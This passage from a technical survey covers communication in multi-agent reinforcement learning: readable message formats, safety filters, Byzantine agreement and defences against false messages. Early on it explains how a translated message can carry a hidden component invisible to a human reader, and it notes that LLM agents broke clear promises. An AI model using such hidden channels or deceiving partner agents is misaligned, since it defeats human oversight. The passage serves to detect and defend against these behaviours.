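where *m* is the agent's message, *e* is the embedding of the example sentence, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Li and colleagues reported that grounding did not reduce task performance and helped agents learn to communicate sooner. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, object that the complexity of the task and the quality of the language model limit this method.

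How much readability reduces the team's performance depends on λ. If λ is small, the agents can ignore the language goal. If it is large, messages can express little beyond what the example sentences contain, so the team does worse whenever the LLM agents failed to mention something important.

A message that translates into a clear sentence may carry information that the sentence leaves out. If a message vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the embedding of the nearest sentence, it has a component of length 0.44 orthogonal to that embedding. The speaker can use this component to send information that a person reading the translation never sees. An evaluator can test for this by replacing each message with the exact embedding of its translation. If the listener then acts differently, it was relying on something in the message that the translation omits. Ordinary language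 doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the LLM agents in the promise experiments broke announcements whose meaning was clear.

### Symbolic messages

Song and colleagues avoid translation by building messages from parts with fixed meanings. Their system, Herm, assigns a long vector to each attribute (such as health or position), each value and each object. It then joins each attribute to its value (binding) and adds the resulting pairs together (bundling).

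A simplified version shows how a reader can take such a message apart. Let every vector consist of randomly chosen entries of +1 and −1, and let binding (⊗) multiply two vectors entry by entry. (Herm uses a more elaborate product.) A message reporting low health and a position on the left is

$$M=\text{HEALTH}\otimes\text{LOW}+\text{POSITION}\otimes\text{LEFT}$$

Multiplying a vector of +1s and −1s by itself gives all 1s, so binding *M* with HEALTH again gives

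$$M\otimes\text{HEALTH}=\text{LOW}+\text{HEALTH}\otimes\text{POSITION}\otimes\text{LEFT}$$

The last term resembles no vector in the dictionary, so the closest match is LOW. This works only if the vectors are long enough. With ten bundled pairs, the typical interference is 53% of the signal for vectors of 32 numbers and 19% for vectors of 256. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that Herm performed poorly with 32 numbers, that 128 were enough for most simple tasks, and that 256 helped in complex ones.

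They tested Herm on four benchmarks. In Hallway, agents in separate corridors must reach the goal at the same moment. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid must team up to collect food. The other two are sets of battles from the video game StarCraft. Herm outperformed all four baseline systems, which were published between 2022 and 2025. The table gives scores without interference for Herm and two systems designed to withstand corrupted messages. These are CroMAC, which sends ordinary neural vectors, and MAIC, which sends numerical advice about actions and is combined here with a protective method called AME.

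| Task | Herm | CroMAC | MAIC with AME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 4 | 100 | 99.3 | 5.3 |
| Hallway 5 | 100 | 98.1 | 3.6 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | 67.2 | 16.3 | 48.9 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | 79.0 | 64.5 | 77.8 |

Scores were not lower with readable messages here, but the comparison can't rule out that readability reduces performance, because Herm also combines incoming messages in a new way. It gives more weight to unfamiliar observations and to the actions of agents in similar situations, and performance collapsed when Song and colleagues removed this weighting. A fair test of readability would keep the weighting and change only the message format. AME also explains the very low Hallway scores, because it is unsuitable for small teams in which every message matters.

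Some drawbacks are clear from Herm's design. Each message contains everything the sender observes and its last four actions, whether or not anyone needs them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot yet decide what to communicate. The long vectors use more bandwidth than a learned code of a few bits. They also make leaks more serious, because anyone who has the dictionary can read the sender's whole observation.

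Herm's messages are more likely to be faithful than translated ones, because a fixed formula computes them from the sender's observations and actions, with no trained component that could develop a private code. In the foraging examples that Song and colleagues published, the decoded text matched the original observations almost perfectly, but the examples do not provide an overall error rate. This applies only to agents that run the formula on their true observations, since a Byzantine agent can just as easily encode a false position.

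A decoded message also does not show how the listener used it, because a trained network still turns the combined messages into an action. The symbolic format makes this easier to investigate, because an evaluator can change LOW to HIGH in one message, keep everything else the same, and see whether the listener acts differently. With an ordinary neural vector, the evaluator would not know which numbers to change.

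## Learned communication under hard safety limits

CommNet's reward penalized both collisions and delay, so its simulated cars could risk collisions to reduce delay. For real cars, drones and warehouse robots, designers can set a safety limit separate from the reward, such as a minimum distance. They can impose it as a constraint during training, or check every action before the vehicle carries it out.

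### A bound on average cost

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with a cost and a limit on that cost. At each step the agents receive a reward *r* and incur a cost *c*, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If all agents share the reward, the task is to find the joint policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le b$$

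*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the single-agent form of this problem and lists other kinds of limit, such as a minimum probability that the total cost stays below a bound. With several agents, each one's cost depends on what the others do, so an agent can exceed its limit without changing its own policy.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price λ, which is never negative:

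$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-b\bigr)$$

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies and estimate the average reward and cost.
2. Adjust the policies to increase *L*, treating λ as fixed.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above *b*, and lower it if the cost is below *b*, in proportion to the difference.
4. Return to step 1 with the new price.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, the agents currently average 0.05, and λ, the penalty per collision, changes by 100 times the difference. The penalty rises by 4, so the agents lose four more points for each collision. If the rate then falls to 0.005, the penalty drops by 0.5.

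Agents that meet this limit still collide once in every hundred episodes, which would mean about ten collisions a day at a junction that handles a thousand such episodes daily. Setting *b* to zero would tighten the limit to no collisions, but λ could then never fall, because the average cost cannot be negative. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers found training unstable at a zero limit. In the paper's own tests, a Lagrangian method with a fast-changing λ showed many spikes in both task cost and safety.

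Averaging can also hide violations. Suppose a constraint function is positive when agents break a rule and negative when they comply with a margin. If the function equals 2 in a tenth of states and −1 in the rest, its average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore set negative values to zero before averaging. The average in this example becomes 0.2, and a policy can bring it to zero only if it almost never breaks the rule.

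### Checking each action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the vehicle and changes an action only if it is unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive throughout a safe set. The set must exclude states in which a collision has not happened yet but is unavoidable.

Suppose two vehicles approach head-on at 10 m/s and can each brake at 5 m/s². Each needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, so together they need 20 m. If they are 15 m apart, braking can no longer prevent a crash. For two vehicles with equal speed *v*, braking power *a* and a gap *d* between them, a suitable barrier function is

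$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{a}$$

The filter requires that *h* never fall too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

When *h* is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero, so *h* cannot become negative. If both vehicles choose the same acceleration *u*, the condition becomes

$$u\le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{2v}-1\right)$$

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the limits are:

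| Gap | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

At 30 m, it changes a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to braking at 2.5 m/s². It does not change a proposal to brake at 3 m/s².

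The filter fails if *h* doesn't account for stopping distance. Suppose a designer uses the gap as *h* and lets it shrink by up to 20% in each step of 0.1 s. The vehicles close 2 m per step, so the filter doesn't require braking until the gap is down to 10 m, half the distance they need to stop. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, identify this short-sightedness as a major weakness of existing filters. Once no possible action satisfies the condition, the filter's guarantee no longer holds.

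### What an agent must know about its neighbours

The limits in the table assume that both vehicles follow them. If one brakes at 2.5 m/s² from a gap of 30 m and the other holds its speed, *h* falls by 15 m per second, but the condition permits a fall of only 10. An agent therefore needs to know its neighbour's position, speed and braking power, and needs some assurance about what the neighbour will do.

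Sensors can supply some of this information, but only within their range. If each vehicle can detect the other only from 15 m away, neither can safely drive faster than √(5 × 15) = 8.7 m/s. A message that arrives from farther away would let both drive at 10 m/s. *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore sets a minimum communication range, equal to the safety distance plus margins for error.

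The number of neighbours changes as agents move, which is hard to handle with a neural network that has a fixed number of inputs. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a graph network. Each agent is a node, and an edge connects it to each agent or obstacle within its sensing radius. For each edge, the network receives the neighbour's relative position and, where speed matters, its relative velocity. It converts each edge into a vector and computes a weighted sum of the vectors. A final layer turns the sum into a value of *h* for that agent. Like CommNet's average, the sum can include any number of neighbours.

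A neighbour that enters the sensing radius could make *h* jump, which would break the condition on the rate of change of *h*. The theory therefore requires a neighbour's influence to fade to zero at the edge of the radius. In the recorded trajectories, the trained weights approached zero there, although training did not explicitly require this.

Finding the closest safe actions for a whole group is a joint problem, because each agent's barrier also depends on its neighbours' accelerations. GCBF+ solves this problem centrally during training and teaches a second network to imitate the solutions. At run time, each agent uses only this second network and its local information. In the first version of the method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), agents exchanged planned actions over several rounds, but in GCBF+ they no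 longer do. A shared policy in effect replaces the messages, so an agent can predict its neighbours only if they follow the same policy, which a human driver or another company's robot would not.

### From a proved barrier to a trained one

Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid graph barrier function keeps a group of any size safe if the group starts in the safe set and every agent's action satisfies the barrier condition. The trained network may not be a valid graph barrier function, because training penalises violations only in the states it samples. The researchers acknowledge that formally verifying the network may be impossible in practice.

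Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 agents, then tested groups of up to 1,024 in a fixed area. In the densest settings, GCBF+ had the highest safety rate (the share of agents that never collide) of the methods tested, and its rate stayed above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. At a rate of 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would still collide at least once. In a separate test with more space, over 98% of agents reached their goals without colliding, even with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles.

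The researchers also flew six small drones that had to swap places, and recorded no collisions in 32 trials. This result alone is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9% per trial, at the 95% confidence level. A laptop received all the drones' positions and computed their commands, so the flights did not test messages between drones.

GCBF+ requires known equations of motion and an existing controller that can steer each agent to its goal. The same group's later method, DGPPO, learns without either. For a given policy, it estimates the worst violation that will occur from now on:

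$$V(o^0)=\max_{k\ge0}\,g(o^k)$$

Here *g* is positive when an agent breaks a limit, and *oᵏ* is what the agent observes after *k* steps. If the agents keep following the policy, this maximum cannot rise, because each step only removes one moment from the future it covers. It therefore works as a barrier function, which agents can learn from their own experience. Training improves task performance where the barrier condition holds and reduces the violation where it fails.

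Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO with three agents in seven simulated tasks, using three training runs and 32 starting positions for each. Its safety rate was close to 100% with the same settings in every task, while the penalty and Lagrangian methods needed different settings for different tasks. Results were similar with five and seven agents in one task. Replacing the learned barrier with the raw safety limit in a transport task lowered the safety rate by about 15%. The method guarantees safety only if its conditions hold in every state, which the researchers say is hard to achieve through learning. They also did not consider random disturbances.

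Physical vehicles add errors that the trained policy does not control. Choi, So and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, used DGPPO to train drones that carry a load together on cables. They trained teams of three to five in simulation and flew teams of up to six. The policy chooses target positions at fixed intervals, and a faster controller tracks them. If the tracking error has a known bound, the policy can keep a larger distance to allow for it. For example, two drones that may each be up to 3 cm off course need 6 cm of extra space.

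Choi and colleagues prove that such a margin keeps the system safe between decision times as well as at them, if the policy satisfies the stricter limits. In the proof, they assume that the observation built from the planned position stays constant between decisions. This may not hold near other moving drones, since a drone moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in a tenth of a second.

### One broadcast per step

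Xu and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for cars by planning a stop in advance. At every step, each car broadcasts its state and route. Each car then calculates how close it would come to its neighbours if they all braked immediately and followed their routes to a standstill. The smallest such clearance, minus a required safety distance, is the barrier value *B*. An action is acceptable if, after all the cars take one step, the new *B* is at least a fixed fraction of the old one.

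For example, suppose *B* is 1 m and may shrink by 20% per step. The two cars then have 0.2 m to divide between them at the closest point, and a car that is approaching the other gets the larger share. Any division is safe if the shares add up to 100%, so each car can check its own action without knowing what the other has chosen. Braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a safe option to fall back on if neither car finds a better action.

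The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The cars move exactly as the model predicts.
- They start in a state from which they can stop safely.
- All of them cooperate and receive every message reliably and without delay.

The guarantee also covers only the sampling instants, which were 0.1 s apart in the tests. Two cars closing at 20 m/s get 2 m nearer between samples. Within those assumptions, the guarantee holds for any policy, because the filter runs an exact check on every action before the car carries it out. GCBF+ has no such check at run time.

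Xu and colleagues measured how often cars collided without the filter, using 16 cars on a roundabout map and 12 on an intersection map. They trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards. The table gives collisions per kilometre, including collisions with lane boundaries.

| Safety reward in training | Map used in training | New map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Barrier looking one step ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
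| Barrier looking ahead to a full stop | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Xu and Alrifaee (2026) reported in *Beyond Safety Filtering* that a barrier-based reward outperformed two hand-designed ones at a simulated intersection. The new results suggest that how far the barrier looks ahead matters a great deal. But even with the best reward, there was more than one collision every two kilometres on an unfamiliar map.

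With the filter on, even policies from an early stage of training had no collisions on either map. In a comparison with 1,264 human drivers recorded over 115 km at a roundabout, the filtered policies had no collisions and shortened the median journey by 14%. If the simulated cars covered a similar distance, this result would still be consistent with a true rate of about one collision every 40 km. The proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a real road only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

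### Late and missing messages

The assumption of instant messages is the hardest to meet. Suppose the two head-on vehicles begin braking when a message reports a gap of 20 m, but the message is 0.2 s old. They have since driven 4 m closer, so only 16 m remain. To start braking with 20 m left, they would have to act when the message reports 24 m. The extra distance equals the closing speed times the message's age, which engineers call the age of information. Charalambous and colleagues list this age as one way to decide which messages to send first.

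| Age of message | Gap needed | Speed of each vehicle at impact if they start at a reported 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | no collision |
| 0.1 s | 22 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 24 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | 7.1 m/s |

If a designer knows the longest possible delay, they can restore the guarantee by adding the distance that agents could close in that time to the required gap. This margin has to be explicit because the required gap alone can be too small to cover the delay. Xu and colleagues required cars to stay 10 cm apart, a distance that two cars closing at 20 m/s cover in 5 milliseconds.

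Lost messages are harder to cover with a fixed margin, because any number can be lost in a row. Suppose a vehicle sends ten messages per second, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost. A margin that covers two missing messages in a row would be too small about once every two minutes. Real losses often come in clusters, for example when a building blocks the signal, which makes long gaps more likely.

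Control theorists have studied delay and data loss mainly for a controller that communicates with its own sensors and motors. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) notes that safety studies of delay have generally ignored lost data. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) includes a delay and a separate loss probability for each direction in its barrier condition. This guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, whereas Xu and colleagues prove that safety is certain with perfect channels.

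Their proof implies a way to handle missing messages between cars. For a car in a recoverable state, braking along its own route is always an acceptable action and requires no information about its neighbours. A car that misses a broadcast could therefore brake until the next one arrives. Messages would need time stamps so that a car could treat a late one as missing. Lost messages would then delay the cars, but the safety guarantee would still hold.

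This works only if the car knows that a message is missing. A vehicle whose broadcasts have never arrived would go unnoticed unless a sensor detected it. With the braking limits in these tests, two cars at the speed limit of 50 km/h must account for each other from about 47 m apart, so the radio or the sensors must be reliable at that distance. A neighbour that broadcasts a false position would defeat the filter even on a perfect channel.

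### What learned messages can add

Such a filter lets designers separate the messages that safety depends on from the ones agents learn to send. The filter can use positions, speeds and routes sent in a fixed format, while the learned messages affect only the actions the policy proposes. If two cars misunderstand each other's learned messages, they may waste time, but the filter still blocks unsafe actions.

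Learned messages could be most useful for resolving deadlocks, such as when two robots meet in a doorway and both wait forever without breaking any distance limit. In the GCBF+ tests, fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded, and Zhang and colleagues suggest deadlocks as a likely cause. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its controller, left obstacles out of its tests of larger groups because of this known weakness. A message that settles which robot goes first could resolve the deadlock without relaxing the distance limit.

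Messages about intended actions could also make filtered traffic more efficient. In Xu and colleagues' system, a car cannot use the part of the shared clearance that its neighbour leaves unused, because neither knows what the other will do. A second exchange could let the car use that space, but it would add delay and another message that could get lost.

There is little direct evidence of how much communication improves safety. The CommNet junction test directly compares cars with and without communication, but none of them had a safety filter. The GCBF+ tests included planners that received no messages and assumed that their neighbours would keep a constant velocity. These planners' success rate dropped sharply as the number of agents grew. This shows that predicting neighbours badly reduces success, but it doesn't show how much messages help, because the GCBF+ agents did not announce their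 actions either.

A clearer test would keep the policy and the filter fixed and compare four conditions: a working channel, a channel that delays messages, a channel that loses some of them, and no channel. If the filter brakes safely whenever information is missing, collisions should stay at zero in all four conditions. The benefit of communication would then appear in journey times and the number of deadlocks.

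## Protection against false and corrupted messages

The collision filter that Xu and colleagues built for cars works only if every broadcast is correct. A broadcast can be wrong for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: radio noise changed some of its bits, an attacker altered it on the way, or the car deliberately sent false information.

Noise corrupts messages at random, so sending each message several times helps. If each copy of a one-bit message has a 1% chance of arriving wrong and the sender transmits three copies, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect most random errors and ask for the message again.

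An attacker who controls the channel can change all three copies and compute a new checksum to match. To prevent this, the sender can compute a digital signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it, so a receiver can reject any message that changed on the way. The attacker can still delay or delete messages.

A false message can still carry a valid signature if the sender is lying, an attacker has taken over its software, or one of its sensors is broken. To protect themselves, agents have to compare the sender's messages with other information, usually from other agents. This works only if enough of the other agents are honest.

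### Agreement when some agents lie

A lying agent can tell different agents different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked when honest agents can still agree on what to do. In their version, a commander orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two requirements:

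1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order it sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no solution exists. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell which, and since the commander may be loyal, it has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant that hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders.

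Agreement is also impossible in larger groups if a third of the generals are traitors. Suppose a method worked for six generals with two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control two of the six parts, which the method could handle, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, so no such method exists. In general, a group with *t* traitors needs at least 3*t* + 1 members to reach agreement.

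Four generals can cope with one traitor by adding a second round of messages, in which each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard from the commander. Each lieutenant then follows the majority of its three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

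The number of messages rises quickly because tolerating each additional traitor requires another round in which agents relay the reports they received. At the minimum group size, the method uses 9 messages to tolerate one traitor, 156 for two and 3,609 for three. Agents send all these messages even when everyone is honest.

The proof assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that receivers know who sent them, and that receivers can detect a missing message. Agents must therefore handle noise and tampering before this method can protect them from liars. If generals can also sign their orders, Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is possible with any number of traitors. A lieutenant that claims to have heard "retreat" must then produce a signed order to retreat, and two different orders signed by the commander reveal that the commander is a traitor.

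The generals can still agree on false information, because a commander that sends the same false order to everyone satisfies both requirements. To reduce this risk, each general can share an opinion and follow the majority. A few traitors can then change the decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided.

Noshiro and Hasebe (2026), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, report that faulty agents lead a standard coordination algorithm to poor solutions. Their version, which uses replication, matched the algorithm's fault-free performance, with extra communication they describe as manageable.

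### Agreement among enough agents

Lamport and colleagues prove that approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, requires as many agents as exact agreement. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *IBGP* (Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem), instead reduce the number of agents that have to agree.

Suppose that catching an animal takes at least *k* hunters, and a smaller group would get hurt. Either at least *k* honest hunters that have seen the animal should attack, or none should. If every honest hunter has seen it, at least *k* must attack.

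A single round of voting cannot ensure this. For example, suppose there are five honest hunters and one liar, with *k* = 3, and a hunter attacks if it counts at least four proposals, including its own. If three honest hunters propose an attack, the liar can send a fourth proposal to only one of them, which then attacks alone. With a threshold of five, the same problem occurs when four honest hunters propose.

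Mao and colleagues solve this with several rounds and a hidden deadline:

1. Every hunter that has seen the animal proposes an attack.
2. In each later round, a hunter keeps its proposal only if it counts at least *k* + *t* proposals, where *t* is the number of liars the group must withstand. A hunter that gives up cannot rejoin.
3. A random source that the liars cannot predict ends the process. The remaining hunters then attack if they count at least *k* proposals.

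With *k* = 3 and *t* = 1, the result depends on how many honest hunters propose.

| Honest proposals | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nobody counts more than three, so all give up |
| 3 | The liar can keep all three in or make some or all give up |
| 4 or 5 | Everyone counts at least four, so all attack |

Only the middle case is dangerous. If the liar makes one hunter give up, the other two count at most three proposals in the next round and also give up. But if the process ends first, they count three proposals, including the liar's, and attack without enough partners. The liar therefore has one chance to guess when the process will end.

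The chance of a failed attack is at most the probability of the most likely ending time. The experiments allowed at most five rounds, so this bound could not be lower than 20%. Reducing it to 1% would require at least 100 possible ending times. That may be acceptable for agents that exchange single bits, but it would be slow for agents that write a paragraph every round.

Mao and colleagues say that their protocol tolerates up to 50% malicious agents, compared with 33% for full agreement, but it approaches that limit only in large groups. To be sure of acting, a group with *t* malicious agents needs *k* + *t* honest ones, or *k* + 2*t* agents in total. With *k* = 3 and ten malicious agents, the total is 23, compared with 31 for full agreement. With one malicious agent, it is five, compared with four. The protocol therefore needs fewer agents than full agreement only when at least *k* of them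 are malicious. In the experiments, malicious agents never made up more than a quarter of the group.

The margin of *t* extra proposals can also prevent cooperation when nobody lies. Three willing hunters could catch the animal, but they give up because each counts only three proposals and the margin requires more. Mao and colleagues measured this effect by varying the margin against attackers that acted at random. At the mildest setting, the score was 0.460 with no margin and 0.162 with a margin of two. A margin of two did best only at the most severe setting, where it scored 0.461 compared with 0.433.

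### Acting on small sets of messages

IBGP protects a joint yes-or-no decision. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more general defence, the ablated message ensemble (AME), which the Herm experiments also used. AME bases decisions on many small sets of messages, so that a few false messages can affect only some of the sets.

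During training, an agent sees only a small random sample of the messages it receives at each step. After training, it runs the policy separately on every possible sample of the same size. If the agent has a fixed list of actions, it takes the one the policy chooses most often. If the action is a number, such as a speed, it takes the median.

The median is safe when more than half of the samples contain no false message. If an agent receives *M* messages, of which *c* are false, and each sample contains *s* messages, the condition is

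$$\binom{M-c}{s}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{M}{s}$$

An agent in a group of ten receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, the other seven form 21 clean pairs (pairs with no false message), which is a majority. If those 21 pairs produce recommended speeds between 40 and 50 mph, the median of all 36 speeds stays in that range, even if the other 15 pairs all produce 200 mph. With three false messages, only 15 pairs are clean, so an attacker can move the median outside that range.

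Smaller samples tolerate more false messages, as the number of clean samples shows:

| Messages per sample | All samples | Clean, 1 false | Clean, 2 false | Clean, 3 false | Clean, 4 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |

An agent that reads one message at a time can withstand four false ones, but it cannot combine information from two partners. Reading messages in groups of three gives the agent more information, but it can then withstand only one false message.

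When an agent chooses from a list of actions, an attacker can win the vote even if most pairs are clean. With two false messages, the attacker may control 15 votes. If the 21 clean pairs split evenly among three actions, each action gets seven of their votes and the attacker's choice wins. The winning action therefore needs at least 16 votes, which guarantees that at least one clean pair recommended it. An agent can check the vote count against this threshold before it acts, as long as it has not underestimated the number of false messages.

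Both guarantees depend on how good the policy's actions are when it sees only clean samples. One clean pair may contain too little information for the policy to choose a sensible action. The median action can also be worse than the actions around it. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left given some pairs and on the right given others, the median may be to drive straight into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range between clean actions may contain unsafe ones.

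AME was tested on nine agents collecting food and ten distributors managing stock. With samples of two messages, agents earned nearly as much reward under one or two attackers as they did without an attack. AME's guarantee does not cover three attackers, but it still outperformed an undefended policy in that case. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that could not communicate.

AME runs the policy 36 times for each decision in a group of ten agents. Using fewer samples saves time, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. Small samples also reduce performance when there is no attack, because agents use less of the available information.

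AME also assumes that honest messages overlap. Suppose only one honest agent can see a pedestrian. Its warning appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. Even if all eight produce a vote to brake, the other 28 can outvote them. The defence can therefore reject a true warning from one agent much as it would a false one, so it is unsuitable where each agent may hold unique safety information.

### Filters and adversarial training

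A filter is meant to identify false messages. One such system, R-MACRL, uses a detector to flag suspicious messages and a second network to reconstruct their correct content. Sun and colleagues note that both parts were trained on labelled examples and designed to stop one false message at a time. An attacker that produces a different kind of false message from those in the examples may therefore get past the filter.

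Filters also damage some true messages. Suppose one message in a thousand is false, and a filter catches 95% of false messages but also flags 2% of true ones. Only about 5% of the flagged messages are then false, so nearly all the messages the filter "repairs" were already correct.

Adversarial training prepares the agents for attacks instead of changing the messages. The designer trains an attacker to harm the team, trains the team against that attacker, and repeats. However, the agents learn to withstand only the attackers they meet in training. For example, if an attacker in the two-state game from the section on learned protocols always swapped X and Y, the listener would learn to reverse every message. The next attacker could then mislead it by leaving the messages unchanged. If attacks in training are too strong or too varied, the listener may learn to ignore messages and lose the benefit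 of communicating.

Sun and colleagues found that adversarial training was no more robust than ordinary training in their tests. Mao and colleagues also compared adversarial training with other defences by freezing the trained agents, training new attackers against them, and measuring the share of the original performance that remained. ADMAC, another system they compared, estimates how reliable each message is and reduces the influence of doubtful ones.

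| Task (honest agents, attackers, agents needed) | IBGP | AME | ADMAC | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey (4, 1, 2) | 96.1% | 62.4% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Predator-prey (20, 2, 4) | 100% | 100% | 54.1% | 16.5% |
| Hallway (3, 1, 2) | 96.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Hallway (10, 2, 5) | 100% | 13.1% | 7.4% | training failed |
| StarCraft, banelings (4, 1, 3) | 98.4% | 92.9% | 64.5% | 20.4% |
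| StarCraft, zealots (3, 1, 2) | 51.5% | training failed | training failed | 6.2% |

These tasks favour IBGP because each requires several agents to act at the same moment, which is the problem IBGP solves. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it works only where agents have a specific target to agree on. AME protects each listener separately, so it does not ensure that two listeners choose the same action. In Hallway, "go" and "wait" may each have support from clean messages, and an attacker can lead one agent to go and another to wait.

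The percentages also leave out how well each method did without an attack, so a cautious method that achieves little even then can still score 100%. IBGP's weak result with the zealots shows another limit. The protocol needs three proposals to be sure of acting, even though two zealots can defeat the enemy. If the enemy kills one of the three while they wait, the remaining two may never attack.

### Spreading reliance across partners

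The harm from a false message depends on how much the team relies on it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that trained agents often rely on a few channels. With T2MAC, a system in which agents learn whom to contact, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication.

The DMAC method trains an adversary to reduce the team's reward while blocking as few channels as possible. The team then trains with those channels blocked, so it has to find other ways to share information. In StarCraft, this raised use of the least-used channel from 8.2 to 15.2 and lowered use of the busiest from 47.3 to 42.5.

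The table gives T2MAC's success rate under an attack that learns which messages do the most damage, followed by its rate without an attack.

| Task | No defence | AME | R-MACRL filter | DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (9 agents) | 27.8%, 81.2% | 37.6%, 82.2% | 33.2%, 80.9% | 60.4%, 83.7% |
| Navigation (7 agents) | 30.1%, 87.4% | 42.4%, 88.3% | 39.8%, 84.9% | 62.7%, 89.5% |
| Traffic junction (10 agents) | 45.8%, 91.7% | 50.8%, 91.9% | 47.4%, 90.8% | 70.4%, 93.8% |
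| Predator-prey (8 agents) | 37.9%, 88.6% | 40.5%, 89.2% | 38.2%, 88.0% | 66.3%, 90.7% |

DMAC did best in every task, even though its training adversary blocks messages but never falsifies them. It also improved results when there was no attack, perhaps because the agents found more useful partners or trained for longer. Average channel use hardly changed in StarCraft and rose by about 9% in predator-prey. The filter lowered T2MAC's normal success rate in all four tasks, by up to 2.5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss in StarCraft to the filter changing messages that were already correct.

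DMAC still lost 23 to 27 percentage points under attack, and it offers no guarantee. At the junction, where success means crossing without a collision, about three runs in ten failed. That failure rate may be tolerable if a separate safety filter prevents collisions, but not if safety depends on the messages.

AME did much worse here than in its designers' tests. One possible reason is that T2MAC agents contact only some of their partners. If two of the three messages an agent receives are false, it can't rely on the majority, even if most of the group is honest.

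### A liar among language models

All these experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested LLM agents in a four-player stag hunt. A player who hunts hare gets 3, and a player who hunts stag gets 10 if all four do and 0 otherwise. In each round, every agent broadcasts one word and then chooses what to hunt. In an earlier experiment with this game, the broadcast raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

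The main group was Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some conditions, one or two of the models were replaced by a script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds, and the agents could see what everyone had said and done in earlier rounds.

With no liar, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With one liar, this could not happen because the liar always hunts hare. The other agents' choices are more informative, so the table shows how often they hunted stag.

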